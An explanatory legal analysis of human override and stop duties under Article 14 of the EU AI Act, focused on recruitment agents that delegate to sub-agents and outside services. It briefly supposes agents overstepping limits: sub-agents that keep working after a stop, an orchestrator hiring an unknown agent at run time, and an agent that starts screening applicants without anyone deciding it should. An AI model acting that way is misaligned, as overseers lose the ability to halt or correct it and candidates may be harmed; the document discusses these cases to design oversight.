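# Human override and stop requirements for high-risk AI systems, including systems of delegating agents

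## What the duty is, whom it binds and when it applies

Human override and stop requirements are legal duties to ensure that people can prevent harm from an AI system, both by rejecting its output and by stopping it while it runs. The fullest set of these requirements so far is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 14 does not apply until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

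The current wording of Article 14, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define "safe state".

The power to intervene in a single decision cannot replace the power to stop the system, or vice versa. Suppose software that sorts job applications rejects a qualified candidate. A recruiter can decline to act on the rejection (disregard it), shortlist the candidate instead (override it) or, if the rejection letter has already gone out, withdraw the letter and reopen the application (reverse it). But the software will keep sorting other applications by the same faulty rule until someone stops it, and stopping it does not help the candidates it has already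 rejected.

### Which systems are high-risk

"High-risk" is a legal category based on the product a system is part of or the purpose it serves, regardless of its safety record.

The product route to high-risk status has two conditions, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks the product before it goes on sale. An AI application in robot-assisted surgery is one example, and an AI safety component in a toy can be another. A safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Features that serve only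 convenience or performance do not count unless their failure would endanger someone.

A system can be high-risk because of its purpose under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs for recruiters and credit scoring that can deny people a loan. A provider can take a system out of the category by showing that it poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

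In both cases, classification depends on the intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system can therefore be high-risk before anyone has used it. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so having a person approve each result does not exempt it. A firm therefore cannot avoid the oversight rules by arguing that its system is under human control, because those rules apply to systems already classified as high-risk.

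Annex I divides regulated products into two sections, and the Act's high-risk rules apply directly only to those in Section A, such as toys, radio equipment and medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains, the EU relies on each sector's own law to include similar requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. In 2026 the EU's legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 will not apply directly to an AI safety component in a factory press. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation.

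Even within Section A, Article 14 may not apply in full. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those in Article 14, where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the systems and requirements concerned. Until it does, a maker of surgical robots can't be sure which text will govern its controls.

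### Providers, deployers and overseers

The provider is the firm or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the firm or body that uses the system under its own authority. "Overseer" is shorthand for what the Act describes as a natural person to whom the deployer assigns human oversight. With CV-sorting software, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the human resources officer whom the employer assigns to watch over the software is the overseer.

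Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, Article 14 requires the provider to build oversight measures into it where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The deployer must then find a competent person to use them. The legal duties therefore fall on the two organisations, but the powers to override and stop the system belong to an individual, who must be human. A firm may use a second AI system to watch the first, but the second system cannot be the overseer.

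A firm can change roles without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an employer that builds its own agent to sift CVs may become a provider, with all of a provider's design duties.

### Agents and delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using tools, with little human involvement between steps. Ordinary CV-sorting software produces a score for a person to act on. A recruiting agent given the instruction "fill this post" might advertise the job, read the applications, write to candidates and book interviews.

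Delegation occurs when one agent hands another a task and the permissions the task requires. The orchestrating agent divides and assigns the work, and a sub-agent receives part of it. The employer's recruiting agent might pass the ranking of candidates to one sub-agent and the reference checks to another run by a different firm. If the overseer stops the orchestrating agent, the sub-agents may keep working, with valid permissions and instructions that nobody has withdrawn. Overriding poses a similar difficulty, because a ranking that the overseer rejects may already have triggered other tasks.

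The Act does not define "agent" or set separate rules for agents that delegate. Annex XIV, which legislators added in 2026, lists "Agentic AI" under "emerging AI technologies" without defining it. The annex is an administrative list of codes for the types of AI system that an outside assessment body is competent to examine. An agent is therefore high-risk on the same grounds as any other AI system, its product or its purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines would assess agents that coordinate linked actions as a whole.

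### The timetable

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III rules would have started.

| System | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| New Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
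| New Annex I products (Section A) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market | Only after a significant design change | The same, counted from the new dates |
| Systems already on the market and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | Unchanged |
| Parts of the EU's large-scale IT systems (Annex X) on the market before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

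The delay happened mainly because technical standards were not ready. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules. Without the delay, firms would have had to comply with broad legal language that had no agreed technical interpretation, and in some countries they would have had no regulator to ask.

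The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amending regulation calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but providers will have to provide override and stop controls from the fixed dates even if no standard on human oversight exists by then.

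### Systems already in use

Article 111 of the Act exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules start to apply to them, unless their design changes significantly after that date. The date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together, and this principle is the same in both.

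The 2026 amendments defined the exemption more precisely. It applies to a product's type and model, so the sale date of each copy does not matter. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a CV-sorting product in November 2027, it may still sell that product to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. Providers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and avoid changing their design afterwards. For some years, two employers could be using similar software when only one of the products is legally required to have a stop control.

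The texts are less clear about how much a provider may change a system before losing the exemption. Article 111 refers to "significant changes" in design. The amending regulation's explanatory recital repeats that test but also makes the exemption depend on the design remaining "unchanged", which is stricter. The law firm Cooley reads the condition as "materially unchanged". A recital of the original Act, reproduced by the firm Mishcon de Reya, equates a significant change with a "substantial modification" and includes changes of intended purpose, which Article 111 does not mention. The question is pressing for agents because their providers often replace the underlying model or connect new tools. None of these texts settles whether a new model in an otherwise identical agent is a significant change. A cautious provider would assume that it is, at least where the new model can take actions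 that the old one could not.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. This deadline is better read as covering only systems already on the market, because the sentence that sets it appears in an article on those systems and begins with "in any case", so it works as a limit on their exemption. On that reading, a benefits office that buys a newly developed Annex III system in 2028 must have working override and stop controls from the first day. Cooley instead treats 2030 as the general date for public-sector systems, which would give new ones nearly three extra years.

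### Which texts bind, and how strongly

The Act's articles and annexes bind providers and deployers directly in every member state. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret the law but create no duties by themselves. The rule that one early sale protects a whole product line is spelled out in a recital, so a provider that relies on it has a somewhat weaker legal basis than an article would give it.

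Harmonised standards are voluntary technical documents that CEN and CENELEC draft at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks each standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since an authority that doubts a system must show that the system falls short. A provider may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirements.

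So far only one standard has this status. EN 18286, on quality management systems, gained it in October 2026, and a provider that follows it is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Article 17 concerns how a provider organises its own work, so a provider could follow EN 18286 fully and still sell a system that nobody can stop. The Commission has also requested a standard on human oversight, but that standard and the others it requested were still in development as of October 2026.

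The gap could be expensive for makers of Annex I products. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keeps that option only if it has also applied standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14. If neither a standard nor a specification on human oversight is ready by August 2028, these manufacturers will need an outside body to assess their products.

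Commission guidelines have the least formal force. They set out how the Commission reads the Act and bind neither firms nor courts. One example is the draft guidelines on classification, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale, will probably still use them as a benchmark, as Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts. The Act also gives guidelines some indirect weight, because member states must take them into account when they lay down and apply penalties. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. Departing from them is not in itself a breach of the law, but a provider that does so should expect to have to explain why its own controls are good enough.

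## Deciding what counts as one high-risk system and who answers for it

Article 14 requires human control over a "high-risk AI system", so a provider has to know where the system ends before it can design a stop control. This is difficult to determine when one agent delegates to others. The overseer's power to stop the system should extend to an outside firm's sub-agent if that sub-agent is part of the system, but Article 14 may give the overseer no power over it if it is a separate system.

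Suppose an employer uses a software vendor's recruiting agent to handle 6,000 job applications. The vendor's orchestrating agent divides the work among three sub-agents. Two belong to the vendor. One ranks the candidates, and the other acknowledges their applications and later sends interview invitations and rejections. An outside firm runs the third, which checks candidates' professional qualifications against official registers and passes the results to the ranking sub-agent. A fourth firm supplies the AI model that the vendor's agents run on. The employer is the deployer, one of its human resources officers is the overseer, and the vendor is the provider, at least initially.

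### From intended purpose to exemption

To classify its system, the vendor first compares the intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. The list is exhaustive, so software does not become high-risk merely because an HR department uses it. The recruitment entry covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular by targeting job advertisements, filtering applications or evaluating candidates.

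The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this entry broadly. Under them, a system evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences the choice between them, so a tool that ranks candidates for a shortlist is high-risk. A tool that helps candidates tailor their CVs is not, because the candidates control it and it plays no part in the employer's selection.

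A provider whose system matches an Annex III use can still claim the exemption in Article 6(3). It has to show that the system's purpose is at least one of the following:

- to perform a narrow procedural task;
- to improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- to detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
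- to prepare for an assessment.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to be exempt, and there is no separate test of how risky it is. The Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly because it removes protections for fundamental rights. For example, software that sorts school applications by grade performs a narrow procedural task, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the labels affect how an official assesses the case.

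A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but predicting how well each of them would do a job is. The ranking sub-agent therefore cannot qualify, however small its part in the final decision. The rule protects recruiters as well as candidates. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's hiring decisions. It might otherwise have qualified, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews.

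A provider that claims the exemption must record the system's purpose, the Annex III use it matches, the condition that applies and the reason the system does not profile anyone. If a market surveillance authority disagrees, it can require the provider to meet the high-risk rules. It can also penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules.

### Where one system ends

A provider can't be sure that a system is exempt until it knows what happens to the system's output. The European Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if they have a joint high-risk purpose, or if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose the exemption. Without this rule, a provider could avoid Article 14 by splitting a recruiting system into parts that each looked procedural. The Commission applies the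 same principle to agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

A procedural or preparatory part can stay outside the high-risk system if it is separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. These tests give the following results for the recruitment chain.

| Part | On its own | In this chain |
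|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent | High-risk, because its purpose is to select candidates | Part of the high-risk system |
| Ranking sub-agent | High-risk, with no exemption because it profiles candidates | Part of the high-risk system |
| Messaging sub-agent | Exempt if it only acknowledges applications or schedules interviews | Probably part of the high-risk system, because it sends rejections based on the ranking |
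| Qualification-checking agent | Exempt if it only confirms a credential | Part of the high-risk system, because its results affect the ranking |
| Model | Not an AI system, so the high-risk category does not apply | A component of the high-risk system |
| The whole chain | – | One high-risk AI system |

The classification of the checking agent depends on how the vendor connects it. The Commission gives an example of an exempt tool that checks bar membership numbers against official registers and reports each as "confirmed" or "not confirmed", with staff following up any problem. In the recruitment chain, the result goes to the ranking sub-agent instead. A lawyer who registered under a former name could be marked "not confirmed", fall down the ranking and never be noticed by a recruiter. The agent does the same task in both cases, but it is part of a high-risk system only when its result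 feeds the ranking. If the outside firm also searched candidates' credit records and social media and returned a risk score, its agent would be high-risk even on its own, because it would be profiling candidates.

The messaging sub-agent is harder to classify. If nobody reviews the rejections before they go out, sending the letter completes the decision about the candidate, and the Commission's phrase "linked actions" seems wide enough to cover it. The vendor could still argue that the sub-agent only carries out decisions and does not influence them. It would have a stronger argument for excluding from the high-risk system a separate tool that only acknowledged applications.

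Even that claim is uncertain, because the draft is inconsistent. One passage removes the exemption from parts of an agentic system only if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, removes it from any part of such a system. The paragraph it cites as support is on an unrelated subject. Until the Commission resolves this, a cautious vendor would treat everything its orchestrating agent directs as part of the high-risk system.

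The European Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, and appears not to have adopted a final text as of early December 2026. The compliance-software firm Secure Privacy reports that the Commission plans to do so by the end of the year.

Treating linked systems as one does not always settle who is responsible for them. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a hospital that links four high-risk systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's surgical risk. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthesia, the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward, and the fourth helps allocate beds. If the first vendor updates its model, the ward alarms may become less reliable even though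 nobody has changed the alarm system. Each product has passed its own assessment, but no vendor sold the four as a combined system.

The same problem would arise if the employer bought the ranking and checking agents separately and connected them itself. The employer would be the most obvious candidate for provider of the combination, since it put it into service for its own use. CERRE, however, treats who is responsible in such cases as an open question.

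### Agents sold for any purpose

The vendor in the example sells a recruiting product, so the product's purpose is clear. Other agents are sold for almost any office task. The European Commission would classify such an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. The exclusion has to be clear, specific and consistent in all the provider's documents, so a line in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the agent shortlisting candidates.

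A provider might challenge this interpretation. The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose, so a provider's ability to foresee a use doesn't prove that it intended that use. The Commission's position is strongest where the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses and weakest where the documents don't address them.

The wording of these documents can determine who has to build the stop control. If the provider of a general-purpose agent does not exclude recruitment from its intended uses, it is the provider of a high-risk system from the start and must comply with Article 14. If the provider properly excludes recruitment but an employer sets the agent up to rank candidates, the employer changes the agent's purpose and becomes the provider. The employer must then ensure effective human control over software it did not write and may be unable to inspect.

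Responsibility is less clear when the use develops gradually. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is unclear whether this makes the company a provider. A low threshold for becoming a provider would impose a provider's duties on many ordinary customers, while a high one would let a general assistant influence hiring without any of the controls that Article 14 requires.

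An agent could also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a general-purpose agent might begin screening applicants after a manager asks it to solve a staff shortage. Article 25, which governs when another firm becomes the provider, is written for cases where someone has changed the system's purpose. CERRE considers the article poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

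### How another firm becomes the provider

Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
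- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

If the employer puts its own brand on the vendor's recruiting agent, it becomes the provider, although the article allows the two firms to allocate the duties differently by contract. The article makes no such allowance for a firm that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it their attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. Together these changes probably make the retailer the provider.

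Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the system for every job it advertises, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings. Each change could alter how the system treats candidates, but whether it is substantial depends partly on whether the original assessment covered it. The wider the range of settings a vendor assesses in advance, the less likely its customers are to become providers by accident.

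CERRE also includes changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance. An employer that removed the vendor's approval step to process 6,000 applications faster would make the system harder to control and might become its provider. If it did, it would need a new conformity assessment, although under the Commission's general guidance on product rules it would not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

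A series of minor updates could have the same effect as one large change. CERRE suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act's implementation, consider requiring periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. These checks would be useful for agents, whose tools and instructions can change many times a year, but they would raise compliance costs.

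Once another firm takes over the role, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate with the new one. The 2026 amendments list what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with a provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

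These provisions could help a new provider considerably with Article 14. For instance, if the vendor knows that its stop command sometimes fails to reach the messaging sub-agent, it should disclose this as a known failure mode.

The original provider does not owe this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An employer that made the change anyway would have all the duties of a provider but no right to the vendor's help under this rule. The vendor might not know about the change, because the Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

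CERRE points out that the exception has no equivalent in Article 25(4), which covers firms that supply parts of a high-risk system. A firm that forbids high-risk uses of its general-purpose agent may therefore still have to help another firm that builds the agent into a recruiting system. *Recital 85*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives this view some support because it calls on providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate closely with providers of high-risk systems that use them as components.

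### Contracts between the firms in a chain

As long as the vendor remains the provider, the outside firm and the model supplier have a more limited role. Article 25(4) requires each of them to make a written agreement with the vendor. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the vendor needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

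The vendor can argue that the capabilities the outside firm must provide under Article 25 include a means of halting the checking agent. Article 25 does not mention stopping, but full compliance includes meeting Article 14, and the vendor may be unable to do that if the overseer cannot halt the agent.

That argument has limits. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a companion paper to CERRE's study of modifications, would let a supplier refuse any request that is not necessary for a specific legal obligation. The outside firm might reply that its agent only reads registers, so the vendor can ignore the results. Schnurr suggests judging requests by how much the supplier's part influences the risks of the whole system. By that test, the vendor has a good case if a failed check can get an application rejected, and a better one if the agent can also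 contact employers or universities.

Article 25(4) concerns only the provider and its suppliers, so the employer has no contract with the outside firm unless it makes one separately. Yet the employer's own officer is the person who will order a stop. The vendor's contract with the outside firm would therefore need to settle several matters that the article does not mention:

- who may order a stop, and how quickly the outside firm must act on it;
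- what happens to checks that are already in progress;
- how the outside firm confirms that its agent has halted;
- whether the outside firm may delegate the work further, and on what terms.

If the outside firm discovers that it wrongly reported a qualification as unconfirmed, the contract should also require it to tell the vendor in time for the employer to reconsider the candidate. Otherwise the overseer can override a rejection but will not know there is a reason to.

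Suppliers often have suppliers of their own. The checking agent might run on a fifth firm's model, which the outside firm rents through a cloud service. Article 25(4) refers only to agreements between the provider and each supplier, but the vendor may not know who made that model. Schnurr proposes that the vendor contract only with the firms it deals with directly, and that each of those firms obtain what it needs from its own suppliers. He finds support in the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, which refers to parts "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

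This arrangement would need far fewer contracts, each between firms that already know each other. Its weakness is that Article 25(4) barely covers agreements further up the chain. If the outside firm leaves stopping out of a contract with its own supplier, the vendor may have no legal way to correct this. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on which duties each firm should pass on.

### What the model supplier owes

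The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks, separately from high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Providers must also make documentation available to firms that build systems on their models. These duties apply whether or not anyone uses the model for recruitment.

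Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement with the vendor. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations on the 2026 amendments that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The amended article expressly covers firms that supply an "AI model".

Firms that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence do not need a written agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A vendor that downloads an open general-purpose model therefore appears to need an agreement with a developer it may never have dealt with. The article contains no procedure for obtaining one if the developer does not reply.

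The vendor can halt its own agents without the model supplier's help, but it needs to know when the model will change. A new version might respond differently to an instruction to stop, or pass on a rejected ranking that the old version would have withheld. CERRE also treats replacing the underlying model as a possible substantial modification. A useful agreement would give the vendor notice of each new version and enough time to retest its controls before the supplier withdraws the old one.

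### An agent hired at run time

The vendor can arrange contracts of this kind only if it knows in advance which firms will take part. Suppose 200 of the 6,000 candidates hold qualifications from a country whose registers the checking agent cannot read. The orchestrating agent searches an online directory, finds an agent that can read them, accepts its standard terms and sends it the 200 names. The vendor has never heard of the firm that runs this agent, and the firm does not know that it is helping to select job applicants.

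The new agent's results affect the ranking, so under the draft guidelines it is probably part of the high-risk system, but the vendor has never tested whether the overseer can stop the new agent. If the original conformity assessment did not foresee such additions, adding the agent might be a substantial modification, because CERRE lists new external tools among the changes that can affect compliance. The firm that runs the new agent has not rebranded, modified or repurposed the recruiting system, so it does not become the provider, and the vendor remains responsible for the whole system.

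Article 25(4) applies to services "used or integrated" in a high-risk system. In ordinary language, that includes an agent hired for a few minutes, so the vendor and the new firm should have a written agreement specifying the assistance the vendor needs. Standard terms that an agent accepts automatically might count as written, but they are unlikely to include help with Article 14 and may forbid high-risk uses. A free service is not exempt merely because it is free, since the exemption depends on an open-source licence.

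Schnurr thinks a written agreement is particularly hard to obtain when the connection is made only at run time. He recommends that Article 25(4) apply only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider about the high-risk system. Otherwise, he argues, rules meant for high-risk AI could also apply to ordinary digital services whose operators do not know how their customers use them.

This is persuasive for a search engine that an agent consults once, but less persuasive for a firm that sells qualification checks to other firms' agents, because that firm can easily foresee that employers will use its checks. The proposal would also suit large technology companies that supply models and cloud services. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the project, although Schnurr presents the views as his own. The amended Article 25(4),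 which the EU's legislators adopted the following month, does not include his proposed limit.

Scholars disagree about how well the Act works for such chains. Engler and Renda, writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies, criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal for assuming a linear chain in which one firm places a system on the market and answers for it. They described seven other scenarios. Article 25 now addresses part of the problem by allowing the provider's role to pass to another party and requiring suppliers to cooperate.

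Schnurr thinks the article can work largely as it stands if the Commission issues suitable guidance. He sees its lack of detail as an advantage because firms can adapt their agreements to different products. CERRE (2025) was more doubtful about agents. It found that they do not fit neatly into the Act's categories of high-risk systems and general-purpose models, because much of the risk depends on how people deploy them. The recruitment chain partly supports both views. The Act works reasonably well when the vendor chooses every sub-agent in advance, because one provider can then assess the whole system and contract for each part, but it is unclear when the orchestrating agent chooses them itself.

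The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether a service hired at run time needs a prior agreement. But those guidelines could not release the vendor from Article 14. Even on Schnurr's interpretation, the vendor would have to ensure that the overseer can control the system, but it would have no legal right to the new firm's help. The safest course is to limit the orchestrating agent to sub-agents whose operators have already agreed to suitable terms, including terms on stopping. If none of these sub-agents can read a foreign register, the orchestrating agent should leave those 200 applications for a person to check.

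## Reading what the override and stop provisions oblige each party to do

Once a vendor knows which agents belong to its high-risk system, it has to work out what Article 14 requires. The article requires the vendor to make it possible for people to override and stop the system, but does not require anyone to do so in a particular case.

### The four main paragraphs

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and Article 16 makes the provider responsible for this. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It matters especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Article 14(3)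 allows both oversight measures that the provider builds into the system and measures that it leaves to the deployer.

Article 14(4), in the European Commission's current text, lists what overseers must be able to do:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system tells them;
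- interpret the output correctly;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

The powers to override and stop are of little use without the understanding that the rest of the list requires. If the recruiting vendor's screen shows only a ranking, the overseer can move a lawyer up but can't tell that the lawyer ranks low because a register search failed.

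### Having the power and using it

Article 14(4) requires that overseers be "enabled", so the provider must make it possible for them to act but does not have to make sure that they do.

| Duty | Who has it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Make override and stopping possible | Provider | Article 14 |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Deployer | Article 26(2) |
| Override or stop in a particular case | Nobody, under Article 14 | Sometimes the instructions for use, Article 26(5) or other law |

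Suppose the human resources officer notices the failed register search and leaves the lawyer at the bottom of the list anyway. If the vendor supplied a working override and the employer chose a competent officer with enough authority, neither firm breaches Article 14 through that omission alone. The officer does not breach it either, because the article gives overseers no duties. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, criticised the Commission's original draft for placing little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities, and the final text did not change this.

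A duty to act can come from other sources. The vendor's instructions might require the officer to review every failed search before a rejection goes out, and the employer has to follow them. Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use in some circumstances. An employer that knowingly lets a discriminatory ranking stand may also break equality law.

An available control can easily go unused. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a transit station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, and the man died ten days later. That button was easier to use than most AI controls because the danger was visible and nobody needed permission to press it.

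According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), EU law scholar Melanie Fink organises Article 14's requirements around three conditions for effective oversight: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. The provider can do a lot to help the officer understand the system. Authority and working environment depend mostly on the employer, which decides whether the officer may halt recruitment and how many files the officer must clear in a day. Oversight can therefore fail even when the provider has met Article 14.

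Fink also warns against using a human overseer as an excuse to relax other safeguards, since people are bad at checking whether algorithmic output is accurate. The best reply is that Article 14(2) makes oversight an addition to the other requirements, so the officer's oversight doesn't excuse a vendor whose ranking is too inaccurate to meet the Act's accuracy rules. But nothing in Article 14 prevents the overseer from becoming what Fink fears, a "liability sponge" held responsible for failures that the overseer could not realistically have prevented.

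### Built in or left to the deployer

Under Article 14(3), the recruiting vendor might build in a pause control and a screen that explains each ranking. The vendor might leave the employer to limit each officer's caseload or to have a second person review rejections of disabled candidates.

The provider chooses the mix of measures, but before the system goes on sale it must identify the ones the deployer must take. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) covers whether these measures are appropriate and feasible for the deployer, whether the provider has supplied instructions for them, and whether the two firms have a way to revise them as new risks emerge. Article 14 does not mention revising the measures, but a provider that updates its agent every month would find it hard to keep oversight effective without doing so.

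The text does not clearly rank the two kinds of measure. "Either one or both" suggests that the provider has a free choice, while "built, when technically feasible" could mean that the provider must build in whatever it can. Which reading is right matters less for a stop control than for other measures, because a deployer can rarely add one to software it did not write. The employer could cut off the agent's access to its email account but could not halt a ranking that runs on the vendor's servers.

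*'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) analyses the content and limits of the oversight requirement in the Commission's proposal, asking who must oversee what and when. In the final Act, the deployer chooses the overseers, who must have competence, training and authority. But the provider still decides which oversight measures they receive, and it has a commercial reason to leave the expensive ones to its customers.

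### What the qualifiers leave open

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". More dangerous or more autonomous systems therefore need stronger controls, but the article provides no scale, and its factors can conflict. The messaging sub-agent has little autonomy because it follows the ranking, yet a wrong rejection can deprive someone of a job. An agent that chooses where to advertise the post has more autonomy but may do less harm to any one candidate. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting oversight to the severity and uncertainty of the risks. This approach would favour strict controls on agents whose behaviour is hard to predict, even if they have caused no harm.

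Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret the phrase more strictly in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, arguing that the level of oversight must match the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. For example, a credit score close to the cut-off for a loan would need more human attention than one far from it. They also say that no existing software for controlling agents does this. Matching oversight to each action would be sensible, but the article refers to the risks of the "high-risk AI system", so a provider can reasonably argue that it may set oversight for the system as a whole.

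"When technically feasible" applies only to measures that the provider builds in. It excuses a vendor from building in a particular measure but not from ensuring effective oversight. The article does not mention cost, specify whose technical ability counts, or settle whether a provider may rely on a difficulty it created. Suppose the vendor's agents share one login with the employer's payroll software, so that cutting off the agents would also stop salaries. That design makes a clean stop infeasible, but giving the agents their own login would make it easy. Since Article 14(1) imposes a duty about design, the vendor should not be able to use its own poor design as an excuse.

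The most disputed qualifier is "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to everything in Article 14(4). On a strict reading, the provider may adjust how it enables each ability but must enable all of them. On a looser reading, it may leave out an ability that would add nothing. The looser reading is persuasive for software that marks one exam paper and then waits for the next, because a stop button would have little to interrupt. A vendor whose agents work through the night and write to thousands of people would have a much weaker case for leaving the button out.

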